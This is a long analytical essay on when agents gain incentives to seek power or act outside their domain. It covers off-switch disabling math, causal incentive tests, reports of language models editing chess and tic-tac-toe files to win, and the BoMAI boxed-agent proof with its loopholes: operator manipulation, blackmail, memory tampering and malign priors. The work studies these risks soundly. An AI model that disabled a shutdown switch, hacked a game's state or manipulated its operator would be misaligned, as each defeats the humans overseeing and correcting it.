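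The calculation compares two sets of reward functions as well as two models. The robot with the map gets the same reward whichever truck it boards. If we kept this reward but gave the robot a complete list of the trucks, it would still take door a only 1/3 of the time, because it would gain nothing from being able to choose a truck. The figure rises to 10/12 only when the reward depends on which truck it boards. More knowledge of the world therefore does not by itself create an incentive to use it, though it can if differences between the trucks later affect the robot's reward.

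Turner found that letting reward depend on only a few features can strengthen or weaken the tendency to seek power. In one small environment, making reward depend only on the shape marked on each state raised the guaranteed share of reward functions favouring the larger side from one half to two thirds. In another case, where reward depended only on whether the agent was alive or dead, equal shares of reward functions favoured survival and death. If every state in that environment could have its own reward, the ratio might be 1,000 to 1 or more in favour of survival.

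### Indifference and avoidance

The robot with the map neither seeks nor avoids the extra options that the trucks provide. It uses door a equally often however many trucks there are, whereas a robot that avoided power would become less likely to use that door as more trucks arrived. Merging states makes an agent indifferent to the real differences that its model leaves out.

An agent with no incentive to gain power may still gain it, so the lack of incentive provides limited safety. Suppose a software agent can log in to a machine as an ordinary user or as an administrator, and its model represents both outcomes as "logged in". The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid administrator rights. If its program breaks ties alphabetically, it will log in as an administrator every time, and anyone who later takes control of the agent will have those rights too.

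Indifference can also harm the agent. If one storeroom has a flooded floor that would ruin the robot's motors, and the map doesn't show the water, the robot will go in as readily as if the floor were dry.

Agents with restricted models can still end up with more real power than chance would give them. Engineers usually want a model to match the part of the world it covers, so options in the model often correspond to real ones, as they do for the controller of a cooling plant.

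### A plan made in one MDP and carried out in another

If the warehouse robot goes through door a, it may block a driver or ride off to another city. We can learn from the theorems how often door a is optimal on the map, but not what happens on the dock after the robot goes through it.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys the harm that agents do in this way. In one example, a self-driving car that minimizes travel time drives fast through a puddle and splashes people on the sidewalk. Its model does not represent the splash as undesirable, so its plan may be optimal by its own standard. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car can't avoid them and still arrive. No theorem about power would predict the splash, because splashing people doesn't give the car more options.

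Missing knowledge can also make an agent do less than it could. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and refused to move. The cars could not continue on their route because they did not know that edging forward would startle the birds. Engineers later added this knowledge. A mismatch between a model and the world can therefore increase or reduce an agent's real influence, and the theorems give no way to predict which.

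Even an agent that can sense a side effect may have no reason to prevent it. As Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, a robot might observe a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. The scratch then makes no difference to its reward, so a plan that scratches the wall scores as well as one that doesn't.

One remedy is to change the environment instead of the agent. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) considers a robot whose model may include only the features related to its task, and which dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The paper proposes that a designer, typically a human, make small changes to the environment, such as rolling up the rug, to reduce this kind of damage without stopping the robot from doing its task.

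## When a domain goal gives a reason to act outside the domain

A designer who rewards an agent only for good chess or valid proofs limits the agent's goal, but the agent may still model more than chess or mathematics. If it also models the computer and the people in the room, it may have a reason to act on them.

### Minsky's proof-seeking machine

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs faster. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the story from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. In the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* version, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

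Like Bostrom's pi calculator, this machine has a purely mathematical goal but a model that covers the physical world. Its actions can affect whether and how soon it finds a proof, though not whether the hypothesis is true. Finding a proof depends on how many possible proofs its computers can examine, and computers are made of matter. A machine whose model includes these facts can therefore plan to acquire matter to help it find a proof.

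In November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, which did not require taking the planet apart to build computers. This does not refute Minsky, because a machine starting work on the problem would not have known how much computing it needed. Even after finishing a proof, a machine would still have a reason to build more computers if it gave some small probability to an error in its own checking and building them took few enough resources.

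### The path from action to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for whether an agent could have a reason to influence a feature of its environment. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The points in the diagram are the agent's decision, D, the utility it maximizes, U, and features of the environment. The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a feature X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from D to X and on to U. An earlier preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), uses the shorter name "control incentive" and proves the same criterion.

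Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on next, so the system may have a reason to change those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The opinions the user held before seeing the posts also affect clicks, but the system has no control incentive on them because the posts can't change them.

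Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the changes no longer affect the reward. This works only if the predictions describe the original user. If they reflect opinions that earlier posts have changed, those changes affect the reward again.

The formal definition imagines changing the agent's influence on X while leaving all its other effects alone. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made decision d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value but the agent otherwise acted as it normally does. There is a control incentive on X if some d gives

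E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

under every optimal policy, where o is what the agent observes before deciding. If D cannot affect X, then X_d is just X, and the two sides are equal. They are also equal if X cannot affect U. A missing arrow at either stage therefore rules out the incentive.

The presence of a path shows only that a control incentive is possible. For any diagram with such a path, Everitt and colleagues show that some choice of numbers produces the incentive, but other choices may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing it requires knowing the causal relationships. The theorem covers a single decision, though choosing a whole policy for an MDP counts as one.

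The definition excludes side effects, such as the carpet that the can-collecting robot wears down, even if every optimal policy causes them.

### A machine with an off switch

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent. With probability 0.1, an operator will switch the machine off before the agent finishes. The agent can disable the switch first, which lowers its payoff by 0.02.

An agent that models the switch compares 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 for disabling it with 0.90 for leaving it alone, so it disables the switch. An agent that has the same action available but no switch in its model predicts that the action will subtract 0.02 and achieve nothing. It compares 0.98 with 1.00 and leaves the switch alone. The two agents have the same goal, run on the same machine, and place no value on survival.

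More generally, let V be the value of the finished task, p the probability of a shutdown, q the probability that disabling the switch works, and c the cost of trying. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V. Trying to disable it is worth (1 − p + pq)V − c. The agent therefore disables the switch when

pqV > c.

All four quantities are estimates in the agent's model. If the model has no switch, p is 0 and the condition fails for any positive cost. In the example, q and V are both 1, so any shutdown risk above 2% satisfies the condition.

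The agent does not have to be sure that the switch works. If the agent assigns probability w to the switch being connected, the condition becomes wpqV > c. With the numbers above, any w greater than 0.2 is enough, so an agent that thinks the switch is probably a dummy may still disable it.

Designers can raise c, the amount the agent loses by taking the action, or reward the agent for being switched off. If the agent receives r when it is shut down, the condition becomes pq(V − r) > c. In the example, a reward of 0.8 or more removes the reason to disable the switch. But if r is greater than V, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off.

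An agent can also have a control incentive that it doesn't act on. Suppose disabling the switch carries a utility penalty of 0.2. The agent then expects 0.80 from disabling the switch and 0.90 from leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, it still has a control incentive on the switch, because its expected utility would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 if the switch stopped working and nothing else changed. The definition covers what would be useful to control, even when the penalty for controlling it outweighs the benefit. If somebody later gives this agent a way to disable the switch with a penalty below 0.1, the agent will use it.

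### The agent's diagram and the true one

Everitt and colleagues analyze the causal structure of the environment. But an agent that plans with a model relies on the causal structure in that model, which may differ from the real one. We should therefore apply the test to both the environment and the model. The switch example gives four combinations of results.

| Path in the agent's model | Path in reality | Agent compares | Agent's choice | Real average result |
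|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 and 0.90 | Disables the switch | 0.98 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 and 0.90 | Disables the switch | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 0.98 and 1.00 | Leaves it alone | 0.90 |
| No | No | 0.98 and 1.00 | Leaves it alone | 1.00 |

When both diagrams contain the path, the agent interferes with the switch and benefits from doing so. This is the case Omohundro and Minsky had in mind.

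The switch might be a dummy that is connected only in the agent's model. Disabling it then gains nothing, because the agent would have earned 1.00 by ignoring it. Disabling it can still do harm. If the agent does so by cutting a cable that also powers a smoke alarm, the alarm stops working.

When the path exists in reality but not in the agent's model, the agent misses an opportunity. Suppose a chess engine's owner closes the program whenever a game goes past 60 moves. The engine's moves affect the length of the game, which affects whether it can finish and win. An engine that models only the board cannot plan shorter games to avoid being closed. It may still play a short game, but only because it rated the moves highly based on the board.

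When neither diagram contains the path, the agent has no reason to act on the feature and would gain nothing if it did. It can still change the feature as a side effect.

The model column predicts what the agent's planning will favour. An engineer who checks only the real diagram would wrongly expect the agent in the third row to disable the switch. But the real diagram shows what the agent could gain if its model improved, so a reassuring result from the model may not last. Breaking the real path is more durable, as with a boxed agent, whose actions cannot affect the outside world until its current episode is over.

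Merged states can also hide a path, for example if the model represents "switch working" and "switch disabled" as one state.

### What an agent has to know about itself

An agent can have a reason to resist being switched off without having a concept of itself. In the switch example, its model only has to predict that once the switch is off, later actions achieve nothing and the task stays unfinished. Pac-Man's "game over" state plays the same role in the power-seeking theorems.

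Some theoretical agents cannot even represent their own destruction. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, describes two abstract computers, Alice and Everett, that take turns sending each other single bits. Alice stands for the agent and Everett for everything else. Alice predicts the next bit by considering a vast number of programs that Everett might be running, but these hypotheses cover only which bits Everett will send. None of them includes Everett erasing Alice's memory or smashing Alice to pieces. Bensinger notes that a volcano would harm a robot physically, not by feeding it unhelpful data.

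Bensinger calls such agents Cartesian, after Descartes, who thought that mind and body could exist separately. *Embedded Agency* applies the word "dualistic" to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the worlds it considers can contain an exact copy of it.

Bensinger imagines Cai, an agent made of tiles in a grid of colored tiles, whose goal is to turn as many tiles as possible grey. Cai needs a model in which some of the tiles are its own body. It also needs what Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis, which links its perceptions to the state of particular tiles. Then it can work out that damage to its sensor tile would distort its perceptions, leading to worse actions and fewer grey tiles, so it has a reason to protect the sensor. This requires only a rough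 model of which part of its body does what.

In the comments, a reader, V_V, doubted that the distinction was so fundamental. V_V argued that an ordinary agent can represent its destruction as a state in which it can no longer earn reward, and that a good enough learner would model itself if that helped it predict events. V_V added that people start out intuitively believing the mind is separate from the body, but learn that drugs and head injuries affect thinking. Bensinger accepted the point about destruction but wanted agents to be able to learn any useful fact about the physical conditions their computations depend on.

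Both are right, and the difference matters for control incentives. A programmer who adds an "off" state may give the agent a reason to care about one switch. An agent that learns how its hardware works may also find reasons to care about the cooling fan, the electricity bill or the account that pays for its server, without anyone having to add these to its model.

Another reader, Adele_L, suggested that the blind spot could act as a safeguard. A Cartesian agent looking for more computing power might notice a computer nearby, start reprogramming it, and destroy itself because it was running on that computer. Bensinger was wary of relying on this, since nobody understood such agents' errors well enough to predict them. The example also shows that an agent without a self-model can still want computers as tools, as a mathematician does. Minsky's machine could therefore have a reason to turn the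 Earth into computers without knowing that it runs on one.

### Language models at the chessboard

A classical chess engine has no model of the computer it runs on, and its only output is its moves. In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told language models to play Black against the chess engine Stockfish and win. According to Fortune (2025), the models entered their moves through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands to a computer. This meant they could also read and change files.

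The security writer Schneier (2025) summarized hundreds of trials with each model in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models, including o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. Klein reported in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two thirds of the time after the researchers told them that Stockfish was exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion".

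Some models ran a second copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, and some tried to replace their opponent. Others overwrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces. Stockfish would resign if it evaluated its position as the equivalent of five pawns behind, so changing the file to give it a bad enough position could end the game.

The last method puts both kinds of agent in one game. The language model edits a file, the edit changes Stockfish's evaluation, and that evaluation ends the game in the language model's favour. Stockfish evaluates the forged position as it would any other. Its model of the game has no state for "somebody has edited the file", so it cannot reject the forged position or restore the old one.

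Whether this was cheating depends on what the instructions allowed. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". David Joerg of Chess.com argued that developers who want an AI to follow rules need to state them explicitly. This is a fair criticism of the word "cheat", but the goal of winning still gave the model a reason to act outside the game. Even if it thought it had permission, it chose to edit the file because it predicted that doing so would help it win.

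The experiment changed the agent's outputs as well as its model, so it cannot show that broad knowledge alone makes the difference. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a contest in which language models play chess against each other and can output only moves. The software checks every move, and a model loses the game if it still hasn't produced a legal one after three retries. These models may know a lot about files, but there is no evident way to edit a file with a chess move. A language model restricted like this may know of a way to act outside the game but be unable to take the first step.

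### Later tests with games and files

Other researchers found similar behavior in simpler games (*Winning at All Cost*, 2025). Models playing tic-tac-toe most often edited the file that stored the board, removing the opponent's pieces, giving themselves an extra turn, or setting up a position one move from victory. Less often, they rewrote the rules or weakened the opponent's program. When the instructions emphasized not losing, however, models frequently quit the game. A goal of not losing can be a reason to end a game that a player trying to win would have a reason to continue.

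Gerson and Aditya adapted Palisade's setup to test whether models weigh trade-offs. They gave GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro a legitimate way to get help, by exchanging points for hints from the game program. In the tic-tac-toe version, a win earned 10 points and a loss or draw deducted 1. As hints required more points, all three models used them less and hacked more. They almost never took a hint that required 11 points, since winning with it was no better than losing. The same trend appeared in chess. The project lasted two weeks and had 20 runs at each hint level, so the exact rates are uncertain.

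The trend fits the switch condition, in which an agent acts outside the intended domain when it predicts that doing so will gain more than it loses. But a model that cared only about points, and was sure its hack would work, would never buy a hint. Gerson and Aditya suggest that the models may have bought hints because of a bias against cheating, but doubt about the hack could also explain it. Suppose one hint is enough to win, a hint costs h points, and a hack succeeds with probability s. Hacking is worth 10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1 points, and the hint is worth 10 − h, so hacking is better when s > 1 − h/11. If a hint costs 1 point, the model should hack only if it is more than 91% sure of success. If a hint costs 5 points, 55% is enough. A model that cared only about points, but whose confidence in its hacks varied, would therefore also switch gradually from hints to hacking as the price of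 a hint rises.

Weaker models, including o3-mini, often bought hints even at 11 points. Their behavior does not fit this kind of calculation, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing every hack to a control incentive.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 21 text games, none of them chess. They kept each game's reward the same but added commands for reading and writing files in a mock file system, where they had planted opportunities to cheat. On average, models used at least one of these opportunities in 17.2% of three-game runs. That average combines quite different acts. Models exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of runs and read a hidden solution in 12.7%. Reading a solution gives a player information but no control over anything. The closest match to a control incentive on an outside feature was editing text that went into the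 opponent's instructions, which models did in only 3.8% of runs.

In separate tests of five models on three puzzles, harder puzzles generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Roth and colleagues also told some models that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they failed. If the models had been protecting themselves, this threat should have given them a stronger reason to cheat. It made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under higher pressure. The models may not have believed the threat, but the result does not support the idea that they hacked the games to survive.

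## A safety proof for a boxed agent that learns its model

An agent has a control incentive on the outside world only if its model contains a path from its actions, through the outside world, to its reward. Designers could build a setting in which no such path exists and let the agent learn this. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents such a design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), and proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent will probably reach a point after which it never has a reason to seek power outside its room. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the work and revises one of its formulas.

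BoMAI starts out like AIXI, considering every world that a computer could simulate, so it is not initially a domain-restricted agent. It uses experience to work out which world it is in. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would probably learn that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If AIXI could control its reward by taking over the world, it would do so. They wanted an agent that learns about as well as AIXI without acquiring this motive.

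### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI displays some text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI is myopic because it maximizes only the total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first completes the episode by giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Another episode begins only when an operator returns and starts one, which locks the door.

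Suppose BoMAI persuades the operator to go out and rob a bank. By then the episode is over and its rewards are final, so the stolen money cannot raise them. The money might affect rewards in later episodes, but BoMAI gives those rewards no weight when choosing actions.

This argument depends on a room that lets no information out. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. They consider the resulting risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's. The design assumes that information travels only through moving matter, vibrations in matter, light and gravitational waves. They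 also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

A second person, the mentor, helps BoMAI learn by choosing the actions in some episodes. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

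In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about an early draft, Cohen (2019) explained that BoMAI doesn't explore by itself because an agent with insatiable curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check whether that led to more reward.

### Useless in fact, useful in the model

The room makes outside action actually useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI has to learn its model, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it will be unambitious only if outside action is also useless according to that model.

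Accurate learning does not guarantee this. BoMAI's predictions provably approach the real probabilities for the policy it follows and for the mentor's policy, but nothing tests its predictions about actions that neither BoMAI nor the mentor takes. Those predictions also affect its incentives, because a planner compares the action it takes with the ones it rejects.

They use the computer's memory to illustrate the problem. The operator enters a reward, and the computer stores it in a memory cell. One model predicts the number the operator enters, and another predicts the number in the cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, these numbers are the same, so both models fit BoMAI's experience equally well. Their predictions would differ if BoMAI tricked the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that ended up changing the cell.

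For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and ordinary work earns a reward of 0.7 per step. BoMAI could instead spend the last two steps persuading the operator, which earns no reward during those steps. With probability q, the persuasion works and something later sets all ten stored rewards to 1.

| Model of reward | Ordinary work | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator enters | 7 | 5.6 |
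| What the memory stores | 7 | 5.6 + 4.4q |

Persuasion wastes two steps under the first model, but under the second it is better than working whenever q is greater than about 0.32. If BoMAI has always worked normally, it has no evidence about which model is right. A successful attack would even support the second model, because BoMAI learns from the rewards in its memory.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a causal diagram do not ensure that an agent in the situation it describes behaves well. They removed the path from the room, but the agent could still learn a model that contains such a path.

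### A prior that penalizes memory

When evidence cannot distinguish two models, the agent's choice between them depends on its prior, the weight it gives each model before seeing any evidence. BoMAI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and, at the start of each episode, picks the model with the most weight to plan with. If two models always give the same probability to what happens, the ratio of their weights never changes, so the prior has to favour the first model over the second.

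BoMAI's models have to include the outside world, because outside events affect later episodes. For example, an operator who has tested BoMAI's advice at home may come back with different questions. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalized models for computing outside events during an episode.

Each model is a program for a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The program reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and writes its predicted observations and rewards on another. It also has two work tapes, a short one with ℓ cells and one with no limit. During an episode, it can move along only the short work tape. Between episodes, it can use both work tapes but cannot write predictions.

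A model that predicts the reward the operator enters can hold the outside world fixed during an episode, simulate only the room on the short tape, and update the outside world afterwards. A model that predicts the reward the memory stores has to simulate the outside world during the episode too. To predict the reward for step 3 before step 4 begins, it has to compute what the operator will do after leaving and whether this leads to tampering. That computation has to fit on the short tape along with the simulation of the room.

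The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. Suppose the second model needs 20 more cells than the first. If β is 1/2, the memory penalty gives the first model about a million times the weight of the second. If β is 1/10, the factor is 10²⁰. The weight also depends on the program in a way the 2019 paper leaves open, so the second model might have an advantage there, but a small enough β outweighs any fixed advantage.

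The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, since a program can use these to store information. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one memory cell, so Cohen and colleagues replaced ℓ with ℓ + log₂S, where S is the number of states.

### Benign models

To prove anything about these models, Cohen and colleagues had to define which ones are safe. This was difficult because a program has no labels showing whether its predicted reward depends on the operator's trip home. An outside event also cannot literally cause a prediction, because a prediction is not an event in the real world. They therefore defined safety by which real quantity a model's predictions match.

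The paper defines a real-world feature as a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world. A model "models" a feature F if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the values of F would have in reality. This must hold at every step and for every sequence of actions, including sequences the agent never tries. Maximizing reward in the model is then the same as maximizing F in the real world.

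A model is benign if it models a feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the current episode. A model of the number the operator has just entered is benign, but a model of the number the memory cell will hold next year is not, because something BoMAI displays could lead the operator to tamper with the cell. A model is also non-benign if its predicted rewards match no real-world feature.

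### From Lemma 1 to the theorem

The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a model that predicts perfectly. They assume that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough for the actions the agent takes uses more memory during an episode than μ does. This accuracy condition is strict because it limits the model's errors over the entire future. The intuition behind the assumption is that keeping track of both the room and the outside world takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. They also assume that μ is one of the models BoMAI considers.

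Lemma 1 shows that BoMAI probably stops using models that need more memory than μ. The proof combines all of these models into a single weighted average, then applies a result of Hutter's that limits how often a wrong model can look much better than the true one. The probability that the combined model infinitely often fits the agent's history at least 100 times better than μ is at most 1/100.

If β is small enough, μ starts with more than 100 times the weight of the combined model. With a probability of at least 99%, the combined model overtakes μ only finitely many times. A heavier model can overtake μ only when the combined model does too, so after some episode BoMAI never plans with a heavier model again. Making β smaller brings the probability as close to 100% as we like.

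The Eventual Benignity theorem is proved by contradiction. After some episode, BoMAI's chosen model always predicts accurately enough, and after some (possibly later) episode, it also never uses more memory than μ (Lemma 1). Suppose BoMAI planned with a non-benign model after both points. That model would be accurate, so by the Space Requirements Assumption it would use more memory than μ, contradicting Lemma 1. Every model BoMAI uses from then on must therefore be benign. A benign model gives BoMAI no reason to influence the outside world, because nothing BoMAI causes there changes its predicted reward for the episode.

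### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes only the long run and gives no limit on how many episodes it takes to get there. A commenter on Cohen's forum post observed about the draft that such a result is consistent with trouble occurring any finite number of times. One successful takeover would be enough. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, but an agent that plans with the memory-cell model may try to cause such tampering.

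Cohen and colleagues admit that their argument about the early period is "hand-waving". They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for plans that require the operator to leave early. It is weaker for the memory trick, in which the operator can leave at the usual time and BoMAI gains by changing rewards it has already received.

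The theorem also doesn't specify a safe value of β, which depends on the unknown μ. A very small β may keep BoMAI from adopting useful models for a long time. The draft had a similar trade-off, although its prior penalized computing time instead of memory. Cohen suggested starting with a β so small that the agent would be useless rather than dangerous, and then raising it. A commenter replied that this requires knowing where the safe range ends, and that an agent within that range might not be intelligent enough to answer hard questions.

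Another commenter doubted that the proof needed special machinery to handle memory tampering. They argued that if BoMAI acted on a false model, its prediction would fail and the model would lose weight, so this could happen only finitely many times. Cohen answered that the aim was a result that did not depend on trying out unsafe plans. That is a good reason to want the machinery, but the theorem does not guarantee that BoMAI avoids unsafe plans before it converges.

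The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for testing learning agents. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. The width was 8 units for a pendulum with 3 state variables and 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But it was only 400 for an easier version of the walking task, which also has 24 variables.

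These results suggest that larger environments tend to need larger networks. The assumption, though, is about whether modeling a room and the world around it takes more memory than modeling the same room alone. Cohen and colleagues say that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data and do not claim that their evidence is conclusive.

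Nobody could run BoMAI either, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" but hope it will guide practical designs. They compare it to minimax, an exhaustive method for searching game moves that preceded the game-playing program AlphaZero. Faster computers would not be enough to adapt the memory penalty to neural networks, because training one does not produce a list of candidate models with the memory each uses during an episode. An engineer would need some other way to keep outside features from affecting predicted reward.

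### Influence through the operator

BoMAI has good reason to influence the operator, who is inside the room and decides the reward. In the forum discussion, the researcher Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI would say no, because otherwise the operator would leave and BoMAI would get no more reward in that episode. This does not violate the theorem, since the answer affects the reward through events in the room.

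More generally, BoMAI has to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues would let a team test an answer outside, then return and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. They also suggest a debate between two boxed agents, in which both lose if the door opens before the end.

Dai also worried that BoMAI might win rewards by convincing the operator of a persuasive but harmful worldview, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely because BoMAI would not choose its words for their effect on the world. The spread would be a side effect, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Dai had objected to calling such an agent "benign", and the published title uses "unambitious" instead.

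BoMAI could also try blackmail, threatening to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous than it sounds because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

One commenter asked whether the box has to work, as long as BoMAI believes it does. A false belief could be enough for a while, but a good learner might discover that it was false.

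### Misleading hypotheses in the prior

Agents like AIXI use a universal prior, which gives some weight to every program that could produce their observations and more weight to shorter ones. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that such a prior may be "malign", because some short programs could contain agents with goals of their own. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu explains that a very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, such as the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off. If the universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve and gain control over much of it, including the part that the program reads to make its predictions.

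These beings could work out that somebody in another world might be relying on that part of their universe. They could supply accurate predictions for a long time, so that the program gained weight, and then supply a false one when it would influence an important decision.

Dai raised this problem for the draft of BoMAI. Cohen replied that whatever algorithm the simulated beings use to predict the operator, a program that runs it directly will be faster than one that first simulates a universe until beings there discover the algorithm and run it. A prior that penalizes computing time should therefore favour the direct program.

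Dai answered that the direct program might be much longer. A fast method for predicting a human could be very complicated, while a universe whose inhabitants have a reason to invent such a method might have a short description. Cohen replied that powerful methods tend to have short descriptions, and that predicting well should take less code than predicting well until it is time to deceive.

Christiano then found a loophole in the draft's prior, which penalized the time a model took to run but not the time needed to produce it. A short program could compute a huge table of predictions in advance and produce a model that only had to look them up. Cohen estimated perhaps a one in five chance that such misleading programs would dominate, called that very high, and conceded the point. The published papers use the memory penalty instead.

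The general argument is still disputed. The writer of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument never made sense to them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* takes it more seriously, because the universal prior does not favour hypotheses in which the predictor itself runs on a computer in the world, but its writer still has many reservations. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a version of the argument that concerns systems trained to imitate people. Their conclusion does not automatically extend to BoMAI, which plans to maximize reward.

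The memory penalty penalizes a program for simulating a civilization during an episode, but between episodes the program can use as much memory as it likes. Simulated beings could do their thinking between episodes and leave a compact set of predictions on the short tape. The intuition behind the Space Requirements Assumption does not clearly rule this out, because such a program would not have to track the outside world during the episode.

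Another commenter described a model that could exploit this gap. It predicts the correct reward for certain actions and zero for the rest, so BoMAI chooses from the first group. Cohen replied that if membership in that group depended on an action's outside effects, the draft's assumptions would exclude the model, and that otherwise the model would be benign.

With the later design, however, simulated beings could choose the favoured actions before the episode began, based on what they expected each action to cause outside. The predicted rewards would then not depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions caused, so the model might count as benign. BoMAI would have no incentive to influence the outside world, but its answers could still serve those beings' plans.

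## How outside structure enters a learned model and how it can be detected

Engineers who train neural networks cannot apply BoMAI's memory penalty, so they need other ways to keep outside features out of a model. To do that, they have to know how such features get in and how to detect them.

A model written by hand can avoid the problem. Suppose an engineer writes a simulator of a cooling plant, with variables for the water temperature, the outdoor temperature and the state of each chiller, and fixed equations that compute their next values. An agent that plans with these equations cannot take the plant's human operators into account, however long it searches, because no variable represents them. The same is true of an agent that learns its own model from the simulator's output, because no operator influenced that output.

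Now suppose the engineer trains a model on five years of logs from a real plant. The logs record the same variables, but people were running the plant. If one crew keeps the water colder than another, the temperatures will reflect the difference, even though the logs have no column for crews. A model that learns this pattern has picked up features from outside the chillers and water it was meant to cover.

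### Four stages of a leak

A leak can go through four stages.

1. The data carry traces of an outside feature.
2. The model represents the feature, so that something inside the model varies with the feature and affects its predictions.
3. The model predicts that the agent's actions affect the feature.
4. The model predicts that reward depends on the feature.

A model can reach the fourth stage without the third, but a control incentive requires both because it depends on a path from the agent's actions through the feature to reward.

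Suppose the agent's reward is the energy it saves. It saves 10 units an hour while a relaxed crew is on duty, but only 6 under a cautious crew, which overrides some of its settings. The relaxed crew is about to go home, but an alarm now would keep them at work for two more hours. The agent can set off an alarm by running a chiller badly, which wastes 5 units. The agent's best choice for the next two hours depends on what its model contains.

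| What the model predicts | Reward without alarm | Reward with alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units an hour, with no mention of crews | 16 | 11 |
| The cautious crew arrives on schedule, and the agent saves less | 12 | 7 |
| An alarm delays the cautious crew, but the agent saves 8 with either crew | 16 | 11 |
| An alarm delays the cautious crew, with whom the agent saves less | 12 | 15 |

Only the agent in the last row sets off the alarm. The agent in the second row knows that crews matter and can adapt to them, for example by waiting for the relaxed crew before it tries an unusual setting. But it has no reason to interfere with the roster, because in its model, its actions can't change who is on duty.

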